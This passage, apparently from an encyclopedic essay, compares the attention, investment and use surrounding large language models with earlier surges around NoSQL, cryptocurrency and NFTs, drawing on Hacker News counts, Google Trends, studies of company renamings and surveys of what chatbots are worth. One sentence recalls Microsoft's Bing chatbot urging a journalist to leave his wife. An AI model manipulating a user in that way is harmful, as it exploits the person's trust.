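# NoSQL, cryptocurrency and NFTs as comparisons for the attention given to large language models

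## The technologies compared and how attention to them is measured

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and its rival, Anthropic's Claude, both run on LLMs. Since ChatGPT's release, LLMs have drawn press coverage, money and users on a scale that few technologies reach. People disagree about how long this will last, and many of them argue from earlier surges of attention to NoSQL databases around 2010, cryptocurrency in 2013, 2017 and 2021, and NFTs (a kind of digital collectible) in 2021.

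People usually make the comparison by saying that AI is blockchain again. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share and keep synchronized, and around 2017 companies in many industries rushed to find a use for one. The newsletter writer defragzone draws five analogies between the two episodes in *AI is the new blockchain* and thinks the technology industry learned nothing from the first. Gediminas Lipnickas, who teaches marketing at the University of South Australia, called AI "a textbook example of a tech hype cycle" in a 2025 essay that Asia Times republished. Prospect's *Escaping the tech hype cycle* (2026) groups the metaverse, crypto and AI together, and opens in 2001 with the excitement over the inventor Dean Kamen's secret project "Ginger", which turned out to be the Segway scooter. Molly White, a long-standing critic of crypto, admits that someone with her background can easily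 look at the AI mania and assume it is all the same. But she thinks that AI tools are more broadly useful than blockchains, and that their costs are similarly monstrous.

### The technologies

A relational database keeps data in linked tables, which programmers query in a standard language called SQL. NoSQL is a loose name for databases, from the late 2000s onward, that dropped the tables, the SQL or the strict transactions (the guarantee that a group of changes goes through completely or not at all) to gain scale or flexibility. Promoters promised that when a site outgrew one machine, the database would spread the data over many and keep running if one of them failed. A programmer in the Hacker News discussion *The Great Migration from MongoDB to PostgreSQL* still makes that case for MongoDB, the best-known NoSQL database, over PostgreSQL, a relational database without such support out of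 the box. People who cite NoSQL as a past craze usually mean the years around 2010.

A cryptocurrency is digital money whose ownership records are kept on a blockchain, so no bank or other central authority has to maintain them. Bitcoin, which dates from 2009, is the oldest and largest. By 2017, Lipnickas recalls, promoters expected blockchains to transform every industry. Attention to cryptocurrency peaked three times in eight years, so it is not a clean example of a technology that rose once and fell. The dates of the peaks also depend partly on the word one looks for. On Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site for programmers and startup founders, Bitcoin was discussed heavily in late 2013, after its price had soared for the first time, while discussion of "blockchain" took longer to build, according to Visual Capitalist's *What Ideas Are Trending Among Tech’s Biggest Influencers?*

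An NFT (non-fungible token) is a unique entry on a blockchain, which a seller usually presents as ownership of a digital item such as a picture. Digital files are easy to copy, and *AI is not a paradigm shift. But it could be useful* (2023) describes NFTs as a way to ensure that only one of an item existed. Strictly, only the blockchain entry is unique, and anyone can still copy the picture. Celebrities promoted NFTs, and some of the largest technology companies drew up NFT strategies. Attention peaked in 2021, and by 2023 writers were already declaring NFTs dead.

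LLMs answer questions, translate and summarise documents, and write program code. Agents, which are LLMs that can operate other software, carry out whole tasks with little supervision. Promoters have promised far more for LLMs than they ever did for databases. In the Hacker News thread *I passionately hate hype, especially the AI hype*, from April 2025, one commenter quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, on having "a real crack at solving all disease" within ten or fifteen years, and asks who ever claimed that for databases. Nobody can yet be sure that attention to LLMs has peaked.

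### Four things that "hype" runs together

Strictly, hype means public expectations of a technology that exceed what anyone has shown it can do. In ordinary talk, the word also covers attention, expectations in general, investment and use. Attention is how much people post, read, write and search about a technology, and expectations are what they believe it will do. Investment is the money that companies and their backers put in, hoping for a return, and use is what people do with the technology. The four often rise together at the start, which is why one word seems enough, but any of them can fall while another rises or holds steady.

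In the Hacker News data that Visual Capitalist discusses, Gmail and the iPad appeared in titles less and less often over three and a half years, although both were close to ubiquitous in that period. A finished product that works gives people little to discuss. Bitcoin was also fading from titles while the market value of cryptocurrencies passed $100 billion.

Expectations of a technology can fall while its use grows. In the annual developer survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to the site's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Over the same three surveys, the share with a positive view of those tools fell from above 70% to 60%, and trust in their accuracy fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, as The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but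 trust is slipping* (2025) reported. The samples are not random. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own channels, so 79% may be wrong for developers at large. This bias matters less for the contrast between the two trends, since both come from the same surveys. Stack Overflow reworded its question about use in 2026, so newer figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

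Expectations of a technology can fall while investment in it rises. In January 2026 the consultancy Gartner (2026) placed AI in the "Trough of Disillusionment" for the whole year, and in the same press release it forecast that worldwide spending on AI would grow 44% over the year, to $2.52 trillion. The trough is the phase of Gartner's hype cycle, a five-phase curve of expectations, in which interest falls after early uses disappoint. By May Gartner had raised the forecast to $2.59 trillion, with technology vendors and the largest cloud companies doing most of the spending.

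Investment in a technology can collapse without its use falling. When the dotcom bubble burst in 2000, investors fled internet companies, but the number of people online kept growing. The reverse happened with the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds that people enter through headsets. Meta, the owner of Facebook, put $80 billion into it, but according to the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), people tried it and dropped it when the novelty wore off.

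The four are still not independent. Pollock and Williams, who study innovation at the University of Edinburgh, argue that analyst firms have turned hype into something that companies manage, and that charts like the one Gartner publishes influence when firms invest and which startups win credibility. One of their cases is Juvo, a financial technology startup that wanted to give people without proper bank access a digital financial identity. Its first pitch failed to win over analysts. It then reworded the pitch to fit a category the analysts already recognised, won their endorsement and secured a partnership with Mastercard. If Pollock and Williams are right, expectations partly cause investment, and where Gartner places AI on its curve influences where the money goes.

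Someone who asks whether AI enthusiasm will last may be asking about attention, investment or use, and the answers could differ. In *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst*, the programmer Stephen Diehl calls language models "genuinely useful tools" and describes how they help with his own code, but he also hopes the speculative culture around them collapses. These views are consistent because he expects use to outlast investment.

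### Attention share and raw counts

Attention is the easiest of the four to count, since posts, articles and searches leave dated records. The simplest measure is a raw count: how many items in a period concern the topic. Attention share divides that number by all the items in the same source and period,

$$\text{attention share} = \frac{\text{items on the topic}}{\text{all items}}.$$

The raw count and the share can move in opposite directions. Suppose a site carries 1,000 posts one year, 50 of them about databases, and 2,000 the next, 80 of them about databases. The raw count has risen by 60%, while the share has fallen from 5% to 4%. A database company can use the raw count to see how much people are writing about its field, but comparing a surge in 2010 with one in 2025 requires the share if the site has grown in between.

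A topic's share of attention can also fall because another topic's share rises, which need not happen with counts. The front page of Hacker News shows 30 stories at a time. If AI stories go from 3 of those places to 12, the places left for everything else drop from 27 to 18. A topic that used to hold 3 places will then hold 2 if the loss is proportional, though programmers may care about it as much as before. A falling share in a feed of fixed size can therefore mean that people lost interest, or only that another topic grew. Claims that NoSQL or blockchain faded have this ambiguity when they rest on shares from years when AI was rising.

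Use has no such ceiling. A developer can take up an LLM and go on running the same database, and neither one displaces the other. (Titles can overlap as well: a post about a database for AI applications belongs to both topics, so shares that a researcher counts topic by topic may add up to more than 100%.)

### Whose attention each source records

Most of the arguments about technology fads draw on four kinds of record, and each one captures a different crowd.

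Comparisons of this kind most often use Hacker News, because its whole history is public and easy to search. The startup investor Y Combinator has run the site since 2007, and Visual Capitalist describes its readers as entrepreneurs, technology professionals and venture capitalists. It is therefore a good record of what interests people in the software business, but not of what interests anyone else. Even on this one site, the result depends on the method. Counting every title that contains a word reflects the interests of the people who submit links. A programmer writing on the weblog blog.8-p.info instead split each year's titles into single words, added up the points readers had given to stories with each word, and kept the top thousand words, which also takes voters into account. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025) relies on a count of AI stories that reached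 the top ten, which is a stricter test still.

Single words are imprecise measures of attention. The same programmer warns that "data" also matches posts about data breaches and "learning" also matches guides to learning Python, so charts of these words overstate interest in big data and machine learning. Product names cause the opposite error. A search for MySQL, a relational database, misses posts about MariaDB, its close offshoot. Changes in a site's readership also make trends harder to interpret. "Startup" has been declining in the weblog's charts since 2011, and the programmer could not tell whether the startup era had ended or Hacker News had become more mainstream.

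Search-interest indices, usually Google Trends, cover a far wider public. Google takes a sample of searches, divides the number for a topic by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the result from 0 to 100. It removes repeated searches by the same person over a short time, shows rarely used terms as zero and adds a little random noise to protect privacy. Google warns that Trends is not a poll, and that a spike shows only that many people searched for a topic, for some unspecified reason. They may be enthusiastic, worried or trying to reach a website. Google News Initiative's *Google Trends* explains to journalists that a falling line does not have to mean fewer searches, because the figure is a share and the topic may only have grown more slowly than searching as a whole.

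Google Trends divides every point on a graph by the graph's highest point, so any topic charted alone reaches 100 at its own peak, provided people search for it often enough to register. Separate charts can therefore show when each topic peaked and how steeply it fell, but not which topic attracted a larger share of searches. If topic A accounted for 20 of every 10,000 searches at its height and topic B for one, both would peak at 100 on separate charts and look equally popular. On a shared chart, B would peak at 5. Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends* demonstrates this change of scale by adding "ketogenic diet" to a chart.

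News counts measure what editors and reporters choose to cover. The GDELT Project monitors online news worldwide and machine-translates 65 languages into English, so one English query can search them all. GDELT Project's *GDELT DOC 2.0 API Debuts* (2017) describes two measures of coverage. The standard timeline shows matching articles as a percentage of all the articles GDELT monitored, because the total varies widely between day and night and between weekdays and holidays. A second mode gives the raw number of matches. By default, an article matches if the phrase appears anywhere in it, so a passing mention counts as much as a feature, although users can require a word to appear several times. Countries with large media sectors carry more weight. The tool's archive begins in January 2017, too late to cover NoSQL's heyday or Bitcoin's first surge.

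Counts of academic papers measure researchers' attention, which shifts more slowly. A paper takes months or years to write and publish, and a grant can keep work on a subject going after interest elsewhere has faded, so papers are likely to peak later than posts. The total number of papers also grows each year, which makes a raw count of papers on almost any active topic look like a boom.

### Three readings of the comparison

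People who accept that the earlier surges are relevant draw different conclusions from them. Some expect enthusiasm for AI to fade as it did for blockchain and NFTs, once buyers notice that the products do not match the promises. Others think LLMs are different because people want to use them, whereas blockchain, as ivoras writes in *Why the AI hype feels different*, had to become "a black market and a lottery" to attract anyone. Still others, including Lipnickas, expect a slump in hype, after which LLMs will spread into the uses that suit them.

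## The argument that AI enthusiasm will fade as blockchain and NFT enthusiasm did

The writer Cory Doctorow (2023) compared AI to cryptocurrency in *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble*, published within four months of ChatGPT's release. Most people who have made the argument since then reason that promoters and investors are treating AI as they treated blockchain, so enthusiasm for AI will collapse as enthusiasm for blockchain did. Proponents disagree about how much will be left afterwards, and several concede more than their titles suggest.

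*The AI hype is just like the blockchain frenzy* (Lipnickas, 2025), republished by Asia Times, compares enthusiasm for AI with the blockchain rush of 2017. Companies joined that rush for fear of missing out, tried blockchain on everything from pet food ingredients to loyalty programmes, and mostly found that it did not fit their problems. Lipnickas sees the same rush into AI since 2023. Shares in the media company BuzzFeed more than doubled after it announced that AI would generate quizzes, but the business kept struggling. The technology news site CNET published AI-written articles full of errors. Still, he grants that AI has "real, transformative potential" and expects it to settle into suitable uses, as blockchain did in trading digital tokens that stand for shares or real estate.

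The columnist in Prospect focuses more on who gains from the forecasts. John Doerr said the Segway might be bigger than the internet, and he stood to profit because his venture capital firm had invested $38 million in it. Venture firms expect most of their investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest, so a wrong prediction does little harm to the person who made it. In Prospect's *Life at the end of the metaverse* (2026), a reporter put on a headset to visit Meta's virtual world and found 29 people in its busiest venue, a parody of a burger restaurant. The reporter complains that the executives and investors who were certain about the metaverse and NFTs are now just as certain about AI, and have not asked why they were wrong.

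Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, a sociologist, go furthest. *The AI Con* (Bender and Hanna, 2025) calls AI a con that enriches a few companies at the expense of other people's work, data and jobs, though it makes exceptions for spell-checkers and for software that helps radiologists decide which part of a scan to look at first.

### Names, money, fear and vague claims

One parallel that researchers have measured quite well is companies renaming themselves after whatever is popular. In December 2017 the soft drinks maker Long Island Iced Tea became Long Blockchain. Lipnickas puts the jump in its share price at 400%, while Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, in *The Impact of Blockchain Related Name Changes on Corporate Performance*, put it at almost 300%. They studied 82 listed companies in 13 countries that changed their names between December 2015 and June 2019. Of these, 31 took a name associated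 with blockchain or cryptocurrency and 51 took some other name. For each company they subtracted the return of its home stock exchange from the return on its shares, and added up the differences over the days after the announcement.

After one day, the crypto-named companies had outperformed their exchanges by 32.06%, compared with 5.50% for the others. After 20 days the leads were 4.99% and 0.03%, and after six months the crypto group's lead was 0.78%. Most of the crypto-named companies had changed only their names. Akyildirim and colleagues call the 0.78% permanent, but that seems too strong a claim for 31 very volatile stocks. When they checked each company separately, none still had a statistically significant gain after a quarter. Jain and Jain (2019), in *Blockchain hysteria*, used a separate list of renamed companies and found that the gains lasted two months and had turned into losses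 by the fifth month.

The timing also suggests opportunism. Only two companies in the sample took crypto names in 2015 and 2016, against 11 in 2017 and 12 in 2018. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019) describes a similar pattern in 8-K filings, in which American listed companies report important events. First mentions of blockchain in these filings rose and fell with the price of bitcoin after a short lag, and the researchers classed 77% of the companies making them from January 2017 onward as speculative.

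The same thing has partly happened with AI. The portfolio manager Owen Lamont, in *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, found 33 companies on major US exchanges that took AI-themed names: four in 2023, seven in 2024, 17 in 2025 and five by April 2026. Some had been named for the previous craze. The NFT Gaming Company became Gaxos.ai, and Global Mofy Metaverse became Global Mofy AI. But Lamont lists 11 of the changes and knows of no spectacular price rise after any of them. The first came in April 2026, when Allbirds, a shoe company that had already sold its brand and other assets, became NewBird AI and rose 582% in a day. By the next day's close, the gain had shrunk to a little over 300%, according to Axios (2026). So for about three years companies adopted AI names, but investors mostly did not bid up their shares, unlike in 2017. Some of the companies moving into AI also have a business there.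 Interactive Brokers' *AI Rebrands* (2026) singles out former crypto miners such as Cipher Digital, which now supply computing infrastructure that the large cloud companies want to buy.

The AI label has attracted venture money much more clearly. *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt from Bender and Hanna's book, reports that venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning companies in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of everything they invested. Many of the startups had no clear way to make money.

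Bender and Hanna include fear of missing out in their definition of hype. Promoters tell managers that competitors will overtake them if they don't use AI, programmers that they will miss deadlines, and teachers that their students will be unprepared. This fear can lead to hasty decisions. Lipnickas's main example is the payments company Klarna, which replaced 700 workers with a chatbot and went back to hiring people for customer support after customer satisfaction fell.

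The last parallel is that claims about both technologies are too vague to be proved wrong. In 2019 Adrian Lee, a research director at Gartner, complained that blockchain vendors did not connect their messages to anything a buyer wanted to do. CIO reported that the word they used most was "transactions". Bender and Hanna make a similar complaint about "AI", a term that covers loan decisions, photo sorting, film recommendations, transcription and chatbots, so a success in one makes the others seem more credible. Prospect's columnist adds that technology companies like to read Gartner's curve as a promise that every product eventually reaches the plateau, which means that a failing product can always be described as not having reached it yet.

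### How promoters and the press built up ChatGPT

The essays assert that promotion drove the enthusiasm. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, tried to show how, using three sets of texts from November 2022 to August 2024. The first was the websites of six chatbots, including archived versions. The second was posts, blog entries and statements by 17 prominent technology figures, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. The third was 86 *New York Times* articles, selected by hand from searches that returned 97 results for "ChatGPT", 46 for "LLM" and 723 for "chatbot". Bareis read the texts for recurring metaphors and story lines, and found four that together made up the narrative.

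Bareis calls one "strategic ignorance". Companies presented programs that predict words as if they were sources of knowledge. ChatGPT's page invited people to "Ask me anything!" when the program could not look anything up. Another is "the weird and eerie", the fascination with chatbots that misbehave, which peaked when the *Times* journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. A third is "the battle", the reporting of AI as a race between technology giants. The last, "crossing the line of the normal", presents AI as either salvation or apocalypse. Bareis includes here the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training for six months, which none of the companies did, and the statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

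Bareis traces the story first to people he calls "hypers", mostly chief executives, investors and well-known thinkers who exploit uncertainty about the future to win attention and money. But he insists that they needed the help of journalists, politicians and a watching public. The press sometimes went further than the companies. The battle metaphor, for example, came more from the *Times* than from the executives. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that talk of a "race" sometimes worried him.

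This is a close reading of one newspaper and a hand-picked set of speakers, so it identifies the stories in circulation but not how much each contributed to the enthusiasm. Bareis says he left out data on investment and share prices. His account of motives is also less certain than his account of the texts. One of the 17 speakers is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who raised his worries about AI with the US Senate, and the wording of a warning can't settle whether it is promotion or sincere alarm. Most importantly for the comparison, Bareis studied only chatbots, and much of his explanation of how the enthusiasm rose would also fit a technology that lasted.

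### What the parallels leave out

These parallels all concern how promoters, investors and managers behaved, and the web attracted the same behaviour in the 1990s. Lamont summarises the best-known study, by Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, of 95 companies that added ".com" to their names in 1998 and 1999. Their shares beat the market by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, whether or not the company did any business on the internet. Around 1960, investors had similarly wanted shares in anything that sounded electronic. American Music Guild, which sold records and record players door to door, renamed itself Space-Tone, and its shares rose from 2 to 14 within weeks.

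The web and electronics both lasted. So of the three renaming booms before AI, two formed around technologies that nearly everyone now uses. One can put the difficulty in terms of odds. Let $R$ be the renaming, $F$ the outcome in which a technology fades and $L$ the outcome in which it lasts. Then

$$\frac{P(F \mid R)}{P(L \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid F)}{P(R \mid L)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(L)}.$$

Companies renaming themselves should raise the odds of fading only if renaming is more common around technologies that fade, in which case the first fraction on the right would be greater than one. Three cases are far too few to estimate that fraction, but they give no reason to think it is greater than one. Rau's explanation of the effect is that when an industry is hot, investors buy any firm with even a vague connection to it. The same problem applies to venture money, fear of missing out and vague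 claims, since none of them was unique to blockchain.

The parallels are better evidence about investment. Lamont argues that in 1999 the wild behaviour of tiny internet stocks was a clue that Cisco, a large, real networking company, was overpriced too. He gives the AI renamings a little weight for the same reason. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, has annual revenue of $216 billion, while Myseum, which rose 129% after renaming itself Myseum.AI, has $550. In April 2026 he doubted that there was a bubble, because companies were not yet rushing to issue new shares. If he changed his mind, that would be a reason to expect share prices to fall, but not to expect people to stop using chatbots. People kept using the internet after the crash of 2000.

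To predict that enthusiasm for LLMs will fade, the argument needs evidence about the technology itself, such as evidence that people use LLMs mainly because of promotion, that an older tool does the same work equally well, or that some obstacle will remain however much companies spend. Sceptics have evidence of this kind for the earlier cases. High transaction costs ruled out cryptocurrency for everyday small payments. Headsets gave people eye strain and motion sickness in 1995, when Nintendo's Virtual Boy flopped, and still did in the 2020s. Meta's virtual world had 300,000 monthly users three months after launch and lost a third of them within months.

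Essays making this argument mostly cite failed LLM deployments: Klarna, CNET, and the automated drive-through ordering that McDonald's cancelled, which appears in an essay from the University of South Australia (2024). These failures are real, but the essayists chose them because they were failures, and nobody has compared them with the number of companies that tried. The evidence about blockchain is also weaker than it looks. Lipnickas writes that about 90% of enterprise blockchain solutions had failed by mid-2019. This closely matches a prediction in a Gartner press release (2019) that by 2021, 90% of the blockchain platforms then in place would need replacing within 18 months to stay competitive and secure. If that is his source, the number is a forecast that platforms would become obsolete, and a company that replaces its platform may well keep using blockchain.

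Some of the forecasts are also old enough to check. The University of South Australia essay said in September 2024 that generative AI was "not transforming business", and in June 2025 Lipnickas thought the hype was tapering off. He was partly right about expectations, since developers' trust in AI tools was falling, but their use of the tools and spending on AI kept growing. Bender and Hanna were more careful about dates, joking in late 2024 that whenever they thought the hype had peaked, something worse came along. The forecast that AI enthusiasm will fade could still come true, but it relies on how quickly blockchain enthusiasm faded, so delay counts against it.

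In *Oh no how what will happen to my pretend-mansion now?*, Karpf responds to a weaker version of the argument, which he saw on social media after Meta gave up on its virtual world. People wrote that promoters had called the metaverse inevitable, but that no technology is inevitable, including generative AI. He thinks this is only partly right. The metaverse's failure refutes the claim that a company with enough money can force a technology on the public, but whether people will also drop LLMs is a separate question.

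### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics can answer that this test is too narrow, because promotion has consequences whether or not the technology deserves it. A review of *The AI Con* in Scroll.in says, "AI doesn't need to work for it to work." Schools, newsrooms and hospitals reorganise around what they expect AI to do. Money is also spent on these expectations, and net.wars' *The AI Con* (2025) credits Bender and Hanna with being among the few to ask what else it could have paid for.

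Bareis traces the effect into policy. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in 2023. In May 2025 she told a budget conference that AI would approach human reasoning the following year, rather than around 2050 as people had once thought. In California, the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped draft a bill that would have made companies test their models and accept legal liability for catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it. The California case fits Bareis's account awkwardly, because if talk of catastrophe was a sales technique, it led to a bill that the large technology companies lobbied against.

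The reply is right that expectations influence budgets and laws before anyone knows how well a technology works. It also changes what the argument predicts. According to Mulvihill (2026), in *CBR*, Bender and Hanna's last chapter warns that the residue of the bubble will be "sticky" and will seep into classrooms, workplaces and governance. NFTs left nothing like that behind. If Bender and Hanna are right, attention and investment may well collapse while institutions that have already rebuilt their work around the software keep using it, because going back would be expensive.

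## The argument that language models are unlike cryptocurrency and NFTs

Many people who dismissed cryptocurrency and NFTs now use LLMs every day, and some of them think this is enough to tell the technologies apart. Christina Wodtke, who counts herself among the Gen X veterans of the web, made this argument in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted on his weblog. She wrote that the old-timers who built the early web "gave blockchain the sniff test and walked away" and rolled their eyes at NFTs, but were building and breaking things with AI as happily as they had in 1995.

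Wodtke accepts much of what sceptics say about promoters. She sees bad actors, inflated claims and venture capitalists who fund anything with "AI" in the pitch, and calls all of it gross but normal when a technology matters. Because promoters behave much the same way whether or not a technology lasts, she looks instead at what excites people who have lived through several booms.

### Veterans as witnesses

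Wodtke neither names nor counts these veterans. People who enjoy coding with AI have more reason to write about it than people who tried it and were unimpressed. Able programmers also disagreed at the time. In June 2025 Willison (2025) linked to an essay by the programmer Thomas Ptacek, who complained that some of the smartest people he knew had a "bone-deep belief that AI is a fad", the next NFT mania. Ptacek thought their arguments were unserious, but Wodtke does not mention people like them.

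The veterans' delight may also partly reflect the kind of person who built websites in 1995. Kellan Elliott-McCrea, quoted in Willison (2026), says that people his age entered technology because they were addicted to the feeling of agency, and that nobody came for the beauty of programming in Perl. He thinks people who arrived later, for a good job or because they loved coding, can reasonably feel a sense of loss.

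The argument is more persuasive when it comes from people who had reasons to hope that AI would fail. In *AI tribalism*, the programmer Nolan Lawson (2026) says he distrusted LLMs because the first people to praise them had been selling "monkey JPEGs". In early 2025 he saw LLMs as amusing toys, unfit for real software. A year later Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was writing about 90% of his code. antirez, the creator of the NoSQL database Redis, does not want AI to succeed economically, yet he wrote in January 2026 that it would change programming forever. He had given Claude Code the design document for changes he had already made to Redis, and it reproduced his work in about 20 minutes.

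trainplace's *On the AI Future and the Crypto Future* (2026), whose author works in the crypto industry, argues that crypto's longest-serving figures now own businesses that profit from each wave of excitement, while some of AI's, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, have spent years trying to slow AI down. This suggests that enthusiasm for AI doesn't come only from people with something to sell, although many other prominent voices in AI do.

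Most of this testimony concerns programming, and there is less agreement about other uses. White, the crypto critic, uses ChatGPT to find a word she can't quite remember, but not to write for her. In *What is AI actually worth?*, Stephen Diehl concludes that, apart from text generation, most prominent uses lose money, harm society or both. He calls AI image generation a fascinating toy that competitors can easily copy.

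### Using something and buying it to resell

Ivan Voras, who writes as ivoras, bases his argument on ordinary people instead of experts. He was a developer and a holder of cryptocurrency during the blockchain booms, and remembers that each new user was hard to recruit. People had to learn what a wallet was and why they would want one when they already had a bank. Most came only for the chance of a large gain. With LLMs, he sees people who worry about their jobs but still use a chatbot to add up their bills or help decorate their living rooms. They notice its mistakes and apparently don't care.

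His observation depends on a distinction between buying something to use and buying it to sell on. The economists Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, call investors' behaviour speculative if the right to resell a share makes them willing to pay more than they would if they had to keep it forever. In simplified form, a buyer will pay a price $P$ only if

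$$P \le u + R,$$

where $u$ is what owning and using the thing is worth to the buyer and $R$ is what the buyer expects to get for it later, allowing for the wait.

Suppose someone pays $1,000 for an NFT and would pay $50 just to have the picture. The other $950 depends on a later buyer. If similar NFTs fall to half their price, the price a buyer can expect to resell for falls too, so the NFT does not become a bargain, and each person who stops buying gives the next one less reason to start. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a letter to a landlord has nothing to resell. That person will keep using the chatbot as long as the help is worth more than it costs, so a lower price makes it more attractive.

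Harrison and Kreps show that the chance to resell an asset can push its price above what anyone thinks it is worth to keep, even when all the buyers reason carefully. In their example, a share pays either one dollar or nothing each period, and two groups of investors disagree about the odds. After a period without a dividend, group A values keeping the share forever at $1.33 and group B at $1.45. But group A will pay $1.75, because it expects group B to become optimistic and pay $1.91 as soon as a dividend arrives. In *Have we been partying like it's 1999*, the economist Paul Krugman describes a cruder version that he takes from Robert Shiller. Early buyers profit from the money of later ones, sceptics start to look foolish and join in, and eventually the market runs out of "greater fools".

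Cryptocurrency fits this pattern closely. *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices* (Auer, Cornelli and colleagues, 2022) tracked more than 200 crypto exchange apps in 95 countries from 2015 to 2022. The number of users and the price of Bitcoin had a correlation above 0.9, and changes in the number of users came about two months after changes in the price, on average. New users might have raised the price, so Auer and colleagues also looked at two events that moved it for other reasons: China's crackdown on Bitcoin mining in 2021 and the unrest in Kazakhstan in early 2022. Both times, the number of new users in other countries responded to the price.

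The nearest equivalent for LLMs is a survey by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), *What is Generative AI Worth?*, which offered each of about 1,900 American users a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI chatbots for a month. From the share who accepted each sum, they estimated that a month of access was worth an average of $124.50 per user. Nobody can resell that access, so the answers reflect the value people get from using chatbots. People mostly used them to look for information, get practical advice and write.

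Valuations varied widely around the average. 12% of users refused even $500, while half would have accepted about $11. A typical user therefore gets something from chatbots but could do without them fairly easily. The offers were also hypothetical, and people who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than most. Still, these valuations came from people who had already used the product, so it is hard to attribute them to promotion alone.

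The contrast between use and resale is less clear in practice. The trainplace writer grants that crypto has valid uses in countries with high inflation, although El Salvador tried Bitcoin as a national currency and reversed course. Some spending on LLMs comes from startups that pay with venture capital, and the same writer describes many of these startups as thin wrappers around OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. If investors lost interest, this demand would fall much as demand for NFTs did.

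### What use does not show about expectations

The fact that people use chatbots to write letters is not evidence that AI will transform the whole economy, or that the companies building it are worth their share prices. Krugman, who thinks that AI has real applications and crypto has hardly any, makes this point with the internet boom of the 1990s. The boom added perhaps 10% to American output but did not justify the price of technology shares. Pets.com failed even though selling pet supplies online made sense. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) called AI "certainly not a passing fad" but left open whether the rush to build data centres was a bubble.

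Noah Smith (2025), in *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About*, compares AI with airlines. Passengers gain enormously from flying, but airlines have made almost no profit. AI could likewise work, spread quickly and still leave its investors with very little. Brad DeLong (2025), in *Yes*, describes the AI bubble as one part reasonable expectation of earning money from real value to users and four parts grifters who have moved over from crypto. He thinks that AI is partly a Ponzi scheme, but that its other elements will keep it going for quite a while.

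Defenders can accept all of this, because their claim is about use. antirez says that programming has changed and that it does not matter whether AI companies get their money back or the stock market crashes.

### How easy it is to try

A chatbot user can start by typing a question into a box, whereas an NFT buyer had to set up a wallet, guard a secret key that no bank could replace and buy cryptocurrency before seeing any benefit. Just over six months after ChatGPT's release, Mougayar (2023), in *A.I. exploded in popularity because it’s so easy to use*, urged blockchain developers to learn from chatbots' ease of use.

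Ease of use probably explains why LLMs spread so fast, but it is weak evidence that people will keep using them. The crypto industry removed much of the difficulty of using crypto. Voras notes that most newcomers used exchanges, or wallets that a company managed for them, and Auer and colleagues count 565 million downloads of exchange apps by mid-2022 (one person could account for several). Once the price rose enough, complexity stopped few people, but the number of users still followed the price.

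Chatbots are easy to try, so people can check promises about them. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot can improve a letter can test it on a real one, whereas someone deciding whether a blockchain would transform supply chains mostly had to trust a consultant or a salesperson. This weakens the sceptics' point about fear of missing out, at least for individuals, but managers who buy AI for thousands of employees still rely on forecasts.

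Voras also says that people seem to want AI everywhere, which goes too far. Smashing Magazine's *No, People Don’t Want More AI In Their Life* (2026) argues that people want help with tedious, exhausting tasks inside the tools they already use, and have little interest in whether a feature is labelled "AI". Both can be right, because Voras is describing people who chose to open a chatbot, while the article criticises companies that add AI to products whose users never asked for it.

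### Judgments that go out of date

Someone who found an LLM useless in 2023 may not find later ones useless. David Crawshaw (2026), in *Eight more months of agents*, reports that Claude Code could write a quarter of his code in February 2025 and nine tenths of it a year later, though he still had to read all of it carefully. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), describes a later and more abrupt change, saying that coding agents basically did not work before December 2025 and basically have since. Crawshaw, who is building a service for running such agents, warns that people who test cheaper models "learn the wrong lessons", and the trainplace writer suspects that many sceptics have only tried the free ones. antirez advises programmers to spend weeks on a test, and to try again every few months if it fails.

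Programmers can check the claim that newer LLMs fix the failures of older ones by giving an old model and a new one the same task. This sets it apart from the similar claim by crypto promoters, who also said that the technology was early and that the next version would fix things. Failures can't disprove such a claim if each one is dismissed as out of date. Lawson and Crawshaw saw LLMs improve in their own daily work, but their reports come from programming, which suits LLMs unusually well. Even there, antirez says that success depends on the kind of programming, and that LLMs do best on isolated work that a programmer can describe fully in text.

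If better models mattered as much to casual users as to programmers, the value that casual users place on chatbots should be rising too. It did rise for a while. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the typical user would have given up a month of access for about 50 cents in December 2024, when their sample was small, about $3 in July 2025 and about $11 in March 2026. But David Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026. A single small drop may be noise, but it suggests that improvements that greatly change a programmer's work can make little difference to a casual user.

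Lawson thinks the breakthrough has already happened, and that developers would keep finding ways to combine language models even if the models did not improve further.

### Whether people would pay the full price

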